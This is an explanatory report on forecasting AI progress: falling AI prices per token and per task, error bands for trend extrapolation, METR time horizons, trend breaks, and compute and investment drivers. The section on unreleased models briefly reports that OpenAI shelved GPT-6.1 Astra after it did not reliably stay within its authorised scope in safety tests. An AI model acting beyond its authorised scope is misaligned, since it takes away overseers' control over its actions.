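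Even a 13-fold fall per year is much faster than the price declines for older technologies. The report gives 1.84-fold a year for DNA sequencing, 1.51-fold for computing and 1.16-fold for lithium-ion batteries. However, it cautions that those are market prices for fairly uniform products, while the AI series combines varied services that keep changing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the chart's AI line before 2023 is an extrapolation, so only part of the chart's five-year fall of hundreds of thousands of times was measured.

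These series also assume a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears. Few customers do that, so most save less than the figures suggest.

### Zhu's price index

Government statisticians would instead build an index of how the price of everything on sale has changed. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built one from 21,024 list prices, covering 3,208 models and 86 providers.

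The usual method for software is to track each product's price over time and average the changes. This works poorly when quality improves through new products. If a company sells a model for $10 and later launches a much better one for $10, the index doesn't move because neither product's price has changed, even though $10 now buys more.

Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from 64 tests, with a method related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted

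log p = α + βθ + δₜ + ε,

where p is the price of a model in a given month, θ is its capability, and β is how much more buyers pay for extra capability. The term δₜ is different for each month and captures how far prices have moved for models of equal capability, while ε is the remaining error. Zhu fitted the equation over 13 months at a time and joined the results, because β fell from 0.79 to 0.45 over the period and a single value would have hidden that change.

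In the paper's first version, the price per token of equal capability fell by 0.73 log points (52%) a year, compared with 0.10 (9%) by the usual method. A revision in November 2026, with prices up to July, lowered these figures to 0.51 (40%) and 0.07 (7%). The quality adjustment still accounts for most of the fall, but 40% a year is only a 1.7-fold drop, compared with 13-fold in Emberson and Roodman's report.

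Most of that gap probably arises because the two series measure different things. Zhu's index gives weight to every model on sale, including expensive ones that few informed buyers would choose, while a fixed-capability series tracks only the cheapest model at that level. Zhu expects that weighting models by use would make the index fall faster. Forecasters need the cheapest offer to predict when someone could buy a given capability for a given sum, and something closer to Zhu's index to predict what the economy will spend on AI.

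The index also depends on which tests are used to estimate capability. Zhu removed six tests on which models of different years scored differently from what their estimated capability predicted, a possible sign that newer models had trained on the questions. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but in the paper's first version the index fell 0.49 log points a year more slowly. The problem of unequal steps affects the price index too, because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order, and the old tests had accounted for much of the distance between early and recent models.

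Zhu's most widely relevant claim was about the price of a task, which he calculated by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a test task. The token counts came from the measurement company Artificial Analysis, which first published them in mid-2026 and measured earlier models only if it was still evaluating them. The task-price series therefore covers 17 months, while the token-price series covers 31.

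With so little data, the length of the fitting window could determine the result. Zhu decided beforehand to use the longest window that left at least 12 points shared by the two series, which turned out to be seven months. Over that window, the price per token fell by 0.51 log points a year while the price per task rose by 0.47, and the first version concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling.

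However, the 95% confidence interval for the task price ran from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise, so the data did not show whether the price had risen or fallen. The evidence for a difference between the two rates was slightly stronger, with an interval that only just excluded zero. Over a 13-month window the result reversed, with the price per task falling faster than the price per token. Zhu set that window aside because it left five monthly movements and the rule required 12. The rule kept him from choosing the window with the more interesting result, but seven months of data were still too few to be informative.

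In the November revision, Zhu withdrew the per-task result. Every interval for the task price included zero, and its direction differed between the seven-month and 13-month windows. The index therefore doesn't show whether task prices kept falling or stopped, and citing Zhu for either claim would be wrong.

The main estimates compare as follows:

| Source | Data | What it prices | Fall per year |
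|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Six tests, to February 2025 | Cheapest list price per token at a given score | Median 50-fold; 200-fold on data since January 2024 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Standard AI tests | Running a test at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Malo and colleagues | Aider, December 2024 to August 2025 | Cheapest run solving 60% of tasks | 39-fold in eight months |
| Emberson and Roodman, in Pplware | Five tests, from 2023 | Cheapest cost per question at a given score | 13-fold |
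| Zhu, revised | All models in the panel, to July 2026 | List price per token at equal capability | 1.7-fold |

The range from fivefold to 13-fold is the most useful for forecasting the cost of a task, because the studies behind it count tokens and cover several tests.

### Do long tasks get dearer faster than they get longer?

The philosopher Toby Ord writes about the cost of frontier AI. He argues that AI agents, which are systems that work through many steps by themselves, can do longer and longer tasks, but that the dollar cost of those tasks may be growing even faster. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) introduces the essays on AI and computing power in which he makes this argument.

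Suppose an agent can do a task that takes a person one hour for $1, and the cost triples whenever the task length doubles. An eight-hour task then costs $27, or about $3.40 for each hour of human work it replaces. A 1,024-hour task costs about $59,000, or $58 an hour. If a person charges $50 an hour for a job of any length, the agent costs more than the person at 1,024 hours, even though it can do the work. METR's chart would show the longer time horizon, but not that there was no financial reason to use the agent for tasks of that length.

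The comparison assumes that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, which Ben West, a participant in the thread, found implausible. If longer projects are worth more per hour, buyers could afford a rising hourly cost. Ord also cautions that METR's limited figures gave him only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

Failed attempts raise the cost further. Ord has proposed a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. On that model, an agent that completes 70-minute tasks half the time for $100 an attempt would complete one-minute tasks 99% of the time for $1.43 an attempt. Including failed attempts, each completed 70-minute task would cost $200 on average, or $2.86 per minute of human work, about twice the rate for the one-minute tasks. But Ord cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure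 declines as a task goes on. Its estimates of the 99% horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so precise prices for very reliable work are not yet dependable.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that hard new tasks can be expensive but disputes how long they stay expensive. Every model in Ord's cost analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis shows what a task costs when models can first do it, but not what it costs a year later.

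Epoch AI's evidence comes from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but reaching that score cost about a third as much, a rate of decline of roughly fivefold a year. This is the reverse of the constructed example at the start, because a buyer watching only the token price would have thought the work was getting more expensive.

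Epoch AI estimates that, overall, the price of a fixed level of capability falls "very roughly" five to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI adds that the fall might slow because very small models may never be capable enough for general work. Models trained to imitate larger ones also do disproportionately well on tests, so the measured fall may overstate the fall for real work.

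Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, and *The Price of Progress* found both patterns at once. If each new task starts out expensive and then gets cheaper, no single task stays expensive, but tasks at the frontier always are. This creates a delay between the date when a system can do a task and the date when a buyer can afford to use it, which a forecast based on time horizons alone leaves out. If the price falls by a factor of F a year, the delay is log(C₀/C₁)/log F years, where C₀ is the first price and C₁ is what the buyer can pay. A fall from $50,000 to $500 takes two years at a tenfold annual rate and 2.9 years at a fivefold rate. If Ord's trend raised the first price to $500,000, the delay would grow by one year at the tenfold rate and 1.4 years at the fivefold rate.

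### Price and cost

All of these series track prices, which can fall even when the seller's costs don't. Suppose a model costs $4 per million tokens to run and sells for $20. If competitors force the price down to $5, it falls fourfold while the cost stays the same. The margin is then only $1, so a forecaster who extended that trend would soon predict prices below $4, at which the company would lose money on every sale.

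*The Price of Progress* tried to separate these causes. It first estimated the price decline for open-weight models alone, because any company can host them and competition leaves little room for high margins. It then divided out the decline in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which the study attributes to better algorithms. This figure is a safer basis for extrapolation than the full five- to tenfold decline, although it too comes from only a short period, 2024 to 2025.

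The price cuts of summer 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell lower costs from lower margins. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI credited efficiency gains, some of which it found by using another of its models to improve how the models run. If so, the cost of running them did fall. But PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within about six weeks, which a price war would also explain. Without the companies' accounts, outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% cut came out of OpenAI's margin.

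After the cut, Luna's price per token was about one-thirteenth of the launch price of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that both models scored 51 at high-effort settings. The comparison leaves out how many tokens each model used to reach that score, so it does not establish that a task became 13 times cheaper.

Discounts create a gap in the other direction, because large customers can negotiate lower rates and companies charge less for work that can wait or for text that a model has already processed. Zhu argues that these discounts have grown, so the prices people pay have fallen faster than the list prices in his index. A company may also sell below cost to win customers and raise its prices later, even while its costs keep falling.

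The cost of supplying an old capability is also separate from the cost of creating a new one. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier language model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies have to recover that money, and one way is to charge a high price for a newly reached performance level. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but do not test, that prices fall steeply at first because the first company to reach a level can charge extra until its competitors catch up.

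Scarcity could widen margins again, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. The studies published that autumn cannot show whether margins have widened, because Zhu's November revision stops at July prices and the Aider figures in Malo and colleagues' October paper stop in August 2025.

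## Turning a trend into a dated forecast with an error band

A forecaster can calculate a date from a starting level and a doubling time, but these don't show how far off the date could be. A forecaster who expects a price to fall 25-fold in two years should also give the range of falls that would be unsurprising. Farmer and Lafond worked out how wide that range should be for technology costs, and checked their answer against thousands of forecasts whose outcomes they already knew.

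### A random walk with drift

There are two ways to add noise to a straight-line trend. In one, each year's price lands a little above or below a fixed line, and a bad year has no lasting effect. In the other, which Farmer and Lafond use, the shocks accumulate:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the price, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n(t) is that year's random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage makes the price 30% higher than expected this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecast better on average than a fixed line, especially over short periods.

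To estimate the drift, the forecaster averages the yearly changes in log price. This average equals the last log price minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so the prices in between don't affect the drift, only the estimate of how much the changes vary. The forecaster then starts at the latest log price and adds the drift once for each year ahead.

### How wide the band should be

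Suppose the forecaster has m yearly changes, with an estimated standard deviation of K, and looks T years ahead. The forecast error divided by K then approximately follows a Student distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom and a scale of

√(T + T²/m).

The first T comes from future shocks. Their variances add up, so T years of shocks have T times the variance of one year's. This uncertainty would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

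The second term, T²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes has 1/m the variance of a single change. The same error repeats every year, so after T years it is T times as large and its variance is T² times as large. The two terms are equal when T equals m. With six yearly changes, error in the drift adds more variance than future shocks do when the forecast looks more than six years ahead.

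The Student distribution resembles the normal bell curve but has heavier tails. These allow for error in K, which is also an estimate, and a poor one when it is based on only a few changes.

In a constructed example, a price fell over six yearly changes by an average of 0.7 a year in base-10 logarithms, or about fivefold, and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.3. The central forecast for two years ahead is a fall of 1.4, or 25-fold. The forecast's standard error is 0.3 × √(2 + 4/6), or 0.49. A 95% band based on a Student distribution with five degrees of freedom extends 2.57 standard errors, or 1.26, to each side. The fall should therefore lie between 0.14 and 2.66, or between about 1.4-fold and about 450-fold.

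That band is very wide for a price that fell every year at a fairly steady rate. A normal distribution would have given a range of about 2.7-fold to 230-fold, so having only six changes accounts for much of the width.

The same calculation can produce a date. The forecaster fixes a target, such as a price 100 times lower than today's, and calculates the chance that the price has reached it by the end of each year:

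| Years ahead | Chance that the price is at least 100 times lower |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 92% |

The central date is 2.9 years away, but anyone who needs to be 90% sure should plan on five years.

### When good years come in runs

The formula so far treats each year's shock as unrelated to the last. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tended to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. Part of this may come from the records themselves, because averaging a moving price over each year makes neighbouring changes look related. They allowed for it by carrying a fraction θ of each shock into the next year, which replaces T + T²/m under the square root with

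[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(T + T²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

When θ is zero, this is the same as the original expression. Their preferred value was 0.63. In the constructed example, that raises the quantity under the root from 2.67 to 3.77, and the band then runs from a price rise of about 25% to a fall of nearly 800-fold. The forecaster can therefore no longer rule out a rise, although the formula is only approximate for so short a record.

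The correction also matters for long records. Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes in the natural logarithm of price, with a drift of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Over 17 years, the central forecast is a fall of 1.7 in log price, or about 5.5-fold. With the correction, the forecast's standard deviation is 1.03, so an unchanged price would be 1.65 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of a price at least that high is 5%. Without the correction, it would be about 1%.

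### The test on 53 technologies

To back-test the method, Farmer and Lafond went through each technology's record year by year, estimating the drift from the previous five changes and forecasting every later year in the record. The 53 technologies included transistors, solar modules, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. Their records yielded 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. Dividing each error by K made the errors comparable across stable and volatile technologies.

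Many of these forecasts overlap, because a forecast made in 1970 and another made in 1971 share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated many artificial sets of technologies with the same record lengths, repeated the forecasts on them, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

The errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but without the correction for correlated shocks, the predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond chose the value of 0.63 because it made the predictions match, so the match in overall size is partly built in. Averaging the values estimated for individual technologies gave only 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. Still, a single value gave good predictions for nearly every period from one year to 20, which was not guaranteed.

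Progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few records were long enough to test this. The data included abrupt changes of trend, so the measured errors reflect their effects.

Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation of the yearly changes was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set, had a rate of 0.84, which is a 2.3-fold decline each year. The constructed example has a rate of 1.61, for which the relation would suggest a standard deviation of 0.54 in base-10 logarithms instead of 0.3. That estimate is itself an extrapolation, to nearly twice the fastest rate in the data, but it is a reason to suspect that a band calculated from a few smooth years of AI prices is too narrow.

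### Forecasting from output instead of time

Wright's law might give more accurate forecasts because it uses data on cumulative output. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 of the same technologies. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by using each technology's actual later output, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

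Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than a simple time trend. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors were similar in size and in the same direction.

The methods agree because cumulative output usually grows smoothly. Adding each year's output to a large existing total averages out the fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues' approximation implies that if output grows 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative output has a standard deviation of only about two points. Plotting price against cumulative output therefore shows nearly the same trend as plotting it against time. For solar modules, multiplying the growth of cumulative output by its estimated effect on price gives a yearly change of −0.1209 in log price, while the time trend alone gives −0.1213.

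A forecaster who gets the same date from both methods therefore shouldn't treat the second as confirmation of the first. If output growth changed and the two dates differed, a forecaster using Wright's law would also have to predict output.

### The technologies that the test left out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. Those 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and gas pipelines. They made this selection from each technology's full record, including the years that the back-test then treated as unknown. Someone forecasting in 1975 would not have known which technologies would keep improving.

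The back-tests therefore show how accurate trend forecasts are for technologies that did improve over the whole record. They are weaker evidence about the chance that a promising early trend fails to continue. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis on randomly chosen halves of their data, but this check can't reveal a bias from leaving out the technologies that failed.

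Farmer and Lafond chose the original 66 technologies mainly because data were available, so these were not a random sample either. Lafond and colleagues warn that records taken from published examples probably have a "strong sample bias". Researchers have more reason to publish a cost curve when the cost fell.

The same selection affects AI forecasts. People extrapolate time horizons and token prices because those quantities have moved so fast, and when a series is chosen for its steepness, part of its recent slope is probably due to luck.

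An error in the other direction arises because some of the records, such as those for television sets, ignore improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond expect better data to give more accurate forecasts. Asking experts instead of using trends has also worked poorly in some cases. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. The formula is still the best available guide to the width of a band, provided the forecaster adds a separate allowance for the trend ending altogether.

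### How the starting year changes the date

In the random-walk model, the drift depends only on the first and last observations, so choosing how much history to use means choosing the first observation. METR's time horizons show how much this can matter. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the 50% horizon, which differ mainly in how far back the data go.

Suppose the forecast starts from a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. That is about what remains of the earlier estimate of 14.5 hours after METR's March correction. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away:

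| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |

The dates span 13 months. METR's 95% interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of only March to October 2027. A forecaster who reports only that interval leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of starting year.

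In Farmer and Lafond's tests, longer histories gave smaller forecast errors, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they could check. That would favour the 196-day figure if the rate of progress had stayed constant, but if it changed in 2023 or 2024, the data from older models reflect a rate that no longer holds.

The drawback of using only recent models is that there are few of them and each measurement is noisy. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the later model is obviously more capable. METR's data show the trend clearly over several years but not over a few months.

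Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, accepts that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but expects the faster growth to be temporary. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and can't keep increasing it at that rate for long. It expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, leaving horizons about ten times longer than they would have been without the fast period.

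A reader of that post saw a similar pattern in the 80% horizons, with little progress after GPT-4, then a rapid climb, then a return to the earlier slope at a higher level. If there was a single jump like that, fitting a trend across it would treat part of the jump as a lasting increase in speed. METR's November update shows no sign of a slowdown so far, although it used a different set of tasks.

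### The starting level has an error too

Farmer and Lafond start from the latest observation, which makes sense for a price that anyone can look up. Starting there is riskier for a time horizon, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches a working month at the end of July 2026 starting from 66 hours, and in November 2027 starting from 5 hours. This 16-month range is wider than the one produced by the choice of starting year.

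The alternative is to start from the fitted line, which averages out some of the measurement error. Malo and colleagues do this with a doubling time of 129 days and get September 2027 for the working month, about three months later than the calculation from Opus 4.6. Their line put the trend at only about seven or eight hours when that model came out. Their September date is too late if the model really was ahead of the trend, and the June date from Opus 4.6 is too early if the model's measurement was too high.

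Their band runs from April 2027 to February 2028. They calculated it by drawing 10,000 random samples of the models, refitting the line to each, and keeping the middle 90% of the results. This captures uncertainty about where the line lies, which corresponds roughly to Farmer and Lafond's T²/m term. It leaves out future shocks and, as Malo and colleagues note, uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, so the true band should be wider.

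One of the original METR study's main authors wrote in a January 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations that many people overstate its precision. Farmer and Lafond's formula does not remove that problem, because they tested it on yearly costs, while METR's measurements come at irregular intervals. METR also warns on the page where it posts new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases.

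### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

All of these dates also depend on the straight line being the right shape. Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off, and the usual model for this is the logistic or sigmoid curve:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and growth in absolute terms begins to slow. Let E(t) be the pure exponential with the same early growth. The ratio of the two is then

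h / E = 1 − h/L.

So when the logistic curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it lies 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it lies 10% below. Here are two constructed logistic curves with the same early growth but different ceilings:

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 hours | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 hours | 17 | 20 |
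| 100 hours | 50 | 91 |
| 400 hours | 80 | 286 |

Measurements as uncertain as METR's can barely distinguish the first three rows. METR's January interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Yet at one doubling every four months, the exponential takes only 17 months to go from 20 hours to 400, and by then the two logistic curves differ more than threefold. The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* had the same difficulty telling curves apart with METR's real measurements.

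### A plateau that the next models passed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. METR had tried a sigmoid curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed on 6 June 2025.

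Ge and colleagues' result depends partly on the scale they used. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised squared errors in its logarithm. On the ordinary scale, missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about ten times as much to the total squared error as missing a 5.4-minute horizon by 100%. The newest models therefore dominate the fit, and a few months of apparently steady growth at the end can determine the inflection point. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimised different errors.

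A sigmoid curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On the suite they used, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A curve that passes close to both and has its inflection point in early June is at about 100 minutes then, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

Later models soon passed that level. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite was 289 minutes, although its interval included the ceiling. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was five hours. Malo and colleagues report an estimate of 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026, slightly above the 16-hour limit of what METR considers reliable. METR had changed its tasks in January, but that raised the horizons of recent models by 55% at most, far too little to explain the difference.

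Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model that treats capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning ability that companies began training into models in 2024. Such a product can look exponential for a long time because one component speeds up as the other levels off. They found inflection points in November 2024 for the underlying language models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough.

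This version of the two-part model followed METR's older exponential trend closely until about July 2026, but both had fallen behind before then. Seven-month doublings from GPT-5's 138 minutes in August 2025 reach only about seven hours by July 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably above that in February.

There may still be a ceiling, but the one Ge and colleagues estimated was too low, and their data were too noisy to locate it. Someone can always fit a new sigmoid with a higher ceiling, and they said they were offering a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast. Their argument that growth may depend on a series of breakthroughs may still be right, since the models that passed the plateau may have benefited from another breakthrough.

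### Why progress that is too fast is still a forecast error

Malo and colleagues back-tested METR's series by fitting an exponential trend to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with the eight frontier models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. A fit that included the later models gave a doubling time of 129 days, and at that rate a factor of 3.6 is about eight months of progress.

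METR's first published trend had a similar problem. A doubling time of seven months implies growth of about 2.4-fold in nine months, but METR reported in its January note that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. This is largely the same evidence, since it involves many of the same models. METR mentioned in the original paper that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had data from only six models to support this.

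The eight misses out of eight are closer to one large error in the slope than to eight separate failures, so they are weaker evidence against the earlier trend than eight independent misses would be. All eight comparisons use the same line, and if its slope was too shallow, every later model would tend to land above it. Malo and colleagues add that the selection of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have contributed.

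A trend forecast is a claim about a rate, so it is wrong if AI improves faster than the trend predicted, even though people who expect rapid progress may be tempted to count that as a success. A good central forecast should have outcomes both above and below it. If forecasters count only slow results as errors, they leave half of all possible errors out of the method's record, and its error band will be too narrow.

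A capability that arrives earlier than forecast also causes practical problems. If a company expects it in December and it arrives in April, the company has eight fewer months to prepare to use it or defend against it.

The miss also reduces confidence in the updated trend. Refitting the line to the newer models gives a shorter doubling time, but the earlier line also fitted the data available at the time. If the slope could change enough to produce a 3.6-fold error in one direction, a forecaster should allow for an error of that size in the other. An error of that size in either direction would move the June 2027 date for a working month by about eight months.

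## What counts as a break in the trend, and how soon it shows

A break is a lasting change in the process behind a trend. Eight later models all beat the trend that Malo and colleagues fitted to data from 2023 and 2024. AI progress may have sped up after 2024, which would be a break, or it may already have been faster than the early data suggested, which would not.

After a break, new readings move further and further from the old line. Other events can also pull readings off the line:

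| Event | What the chart shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Break | The gap from the old line keeps growing | See whether later models on the same measure drift further away |
| Noise | One reading is unusually high or low | Wait for the next readings to return to the line |
| One-off jump | A gap opens and then stays the same size | See whether later models run parallel to the old line |
| Saturation | Strong systems bunch together, or their error bars widen | Give the same systems harder tasks |
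| Redefined measure | The line shifts when the test changes | Score old systems on the new version |
| Withheld release | No new points appear, then a large step | Date systems by the end of training |

Measurement noise can hide several months of progress. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the researcher who wrote METR's January note on limitations had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Those values are 0.9 doublings apart, or about three and a half months of progress if horizons double every four months. A single model three months behind the trend is therefore little evidence of a slowdown.

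A one-off jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount. If a model gains one extra doubling and horizons then keep doubling every four months, each milestone arrives four months early. If the doubling time itself falls from four months to three, a milestone six doublings away arrives six months early, and one twelve doublings away arrives a year early. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a shorter doubling time will therefore make larger errors on more distant milestones.

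### Models that companies don't release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but dropped the plan after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A chart of public releases would not include this model, even though OpenAI had built it.

Gaps between releases can mislead a forecaster. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles its time horizon every four months, but the company releases nothing for eight months. The public series falls two doublings behind the trend while internal capability stays on trend. When the company releases its best model, the series rises by two doublings at once. Someone who saw only the releases might report a slowdown and then an acceleration, although neither happened.

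The same problem appears in real data on Anthropic's models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

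Which data series to use depends on the forecast. A shelved model is a delay if the forecast is about what customers can buy, but a missing observation if it is about what companies can build. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra does not prove that OpenAI's capabilities stayed on trend, because a failed safety test does not show how capable a model is. A company that pauses training, however, may slow its capability gains as well as its releases.

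### What keeps the capability slope going

To judge whether a trend is likely to break, a forecaster needs to know what has been driving it. Epoch AI regards computing power, or compute, as the main driver of AI progress. Investment buys compute, more compute produces more capable models, and the models' economic value attracts further investment. In this account, better algorithms and more data matter mainly because they let companies use more compute.

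Epoch AI treats extrapolation as the baseline. It examined whether compute, investment, data, hardware or energy would interrupt the trend before 2030, and found no compelling argument that any of them would. It considered the most credible causes of a deviation to be a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI, such as automating much of the research.

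Its 2025 estimates of growth show that the inputs do not all grow at the same rate:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold |
| Revenue of frontier AI companies | 3-fold |
| Training data for general-purpose models | 2.7-fold |
| Installed capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3-fold |
| Power demand of frontier AI | 2.1-fold |

Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only while each run takes a larger share of them. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs used about 2.5% of installed capacity, so that share can grow at most about 40-fold. At the rates in the table, the largest run would need every leading AI chip in the world after five to seven years. In practice, the limit would apply sooner because several companies compete for the chips and also need them to serve customers.

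Training runs have also become longer, and that can't continue for many years either. A company that waits can train on better chips with better algorithms, so a run of much more than six months makes little sense. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman discussed training compute growth slowing from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold once runs stop lengthening. Companies could keep up the fivefold pace for a couple more years by using whole data centres for single runs, but Edelman didn't expect them to. A thousandfold increase would take about 4.3 years at a fivefold rate and 6.3 years at a threefold rate, so the difference between these rates alone moves Epoch AI's 2030 projection by about two years.

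Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) blames the growth of AI computing for a year-long shortage of computer components with no end in sight. AI chips also need fast memory and specialised packaging, so the scarcest part limits how many chips companies can install. Electricity is the next constraint. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to need gigawatts, close to the average demand of a large city, and companies to spread the work across several data centres.

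Epoch AI's threefold revenue trend suggests that companies could not sustain the growth in investment from sales unless sales growth sped up, which it has. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 to date. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

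A hypothetical example shows how strong that effect can be. If one company starts with 90% of the combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A forecaster who looks only at the total would see a break in the trend, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

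### Research effort and AI's help with it

Capability also depends on how many people work on AI and how much each of them gets done. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This does not make research eight times faster, because researchers also have to choose ideas, run experiments and interpret results.

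In July, METR (2026) estimated how much a researcher's output would rise if they produced eight times as much code and used to spend half of their working time on it. The estimate used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economics formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If code has a power of one half and the other inputs stay the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. A related formula gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

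METR also warned that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. If only half the code were useful, useful code would have risen fourfold instead of eightfold, and the researcher's output would double. That would not double the company's rate of progress, because faster researchers still need compute to test their ideas.

### When spending stops growing

Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Suppose spending grows 2.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold. Training compute then grows 3.5-fold a year, which is between Epoch AI's estimate and the slower rate that Sevilla and Edelman discussed.

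If investors hold spending at its current level, compute growth falls back to 1.4-fold a year, even if none of them loses money or leaves the industry. On a logarithmic scale, that is 3.7 times slower, so a thousandfold increase would take 20.5 years instead of 5.5.

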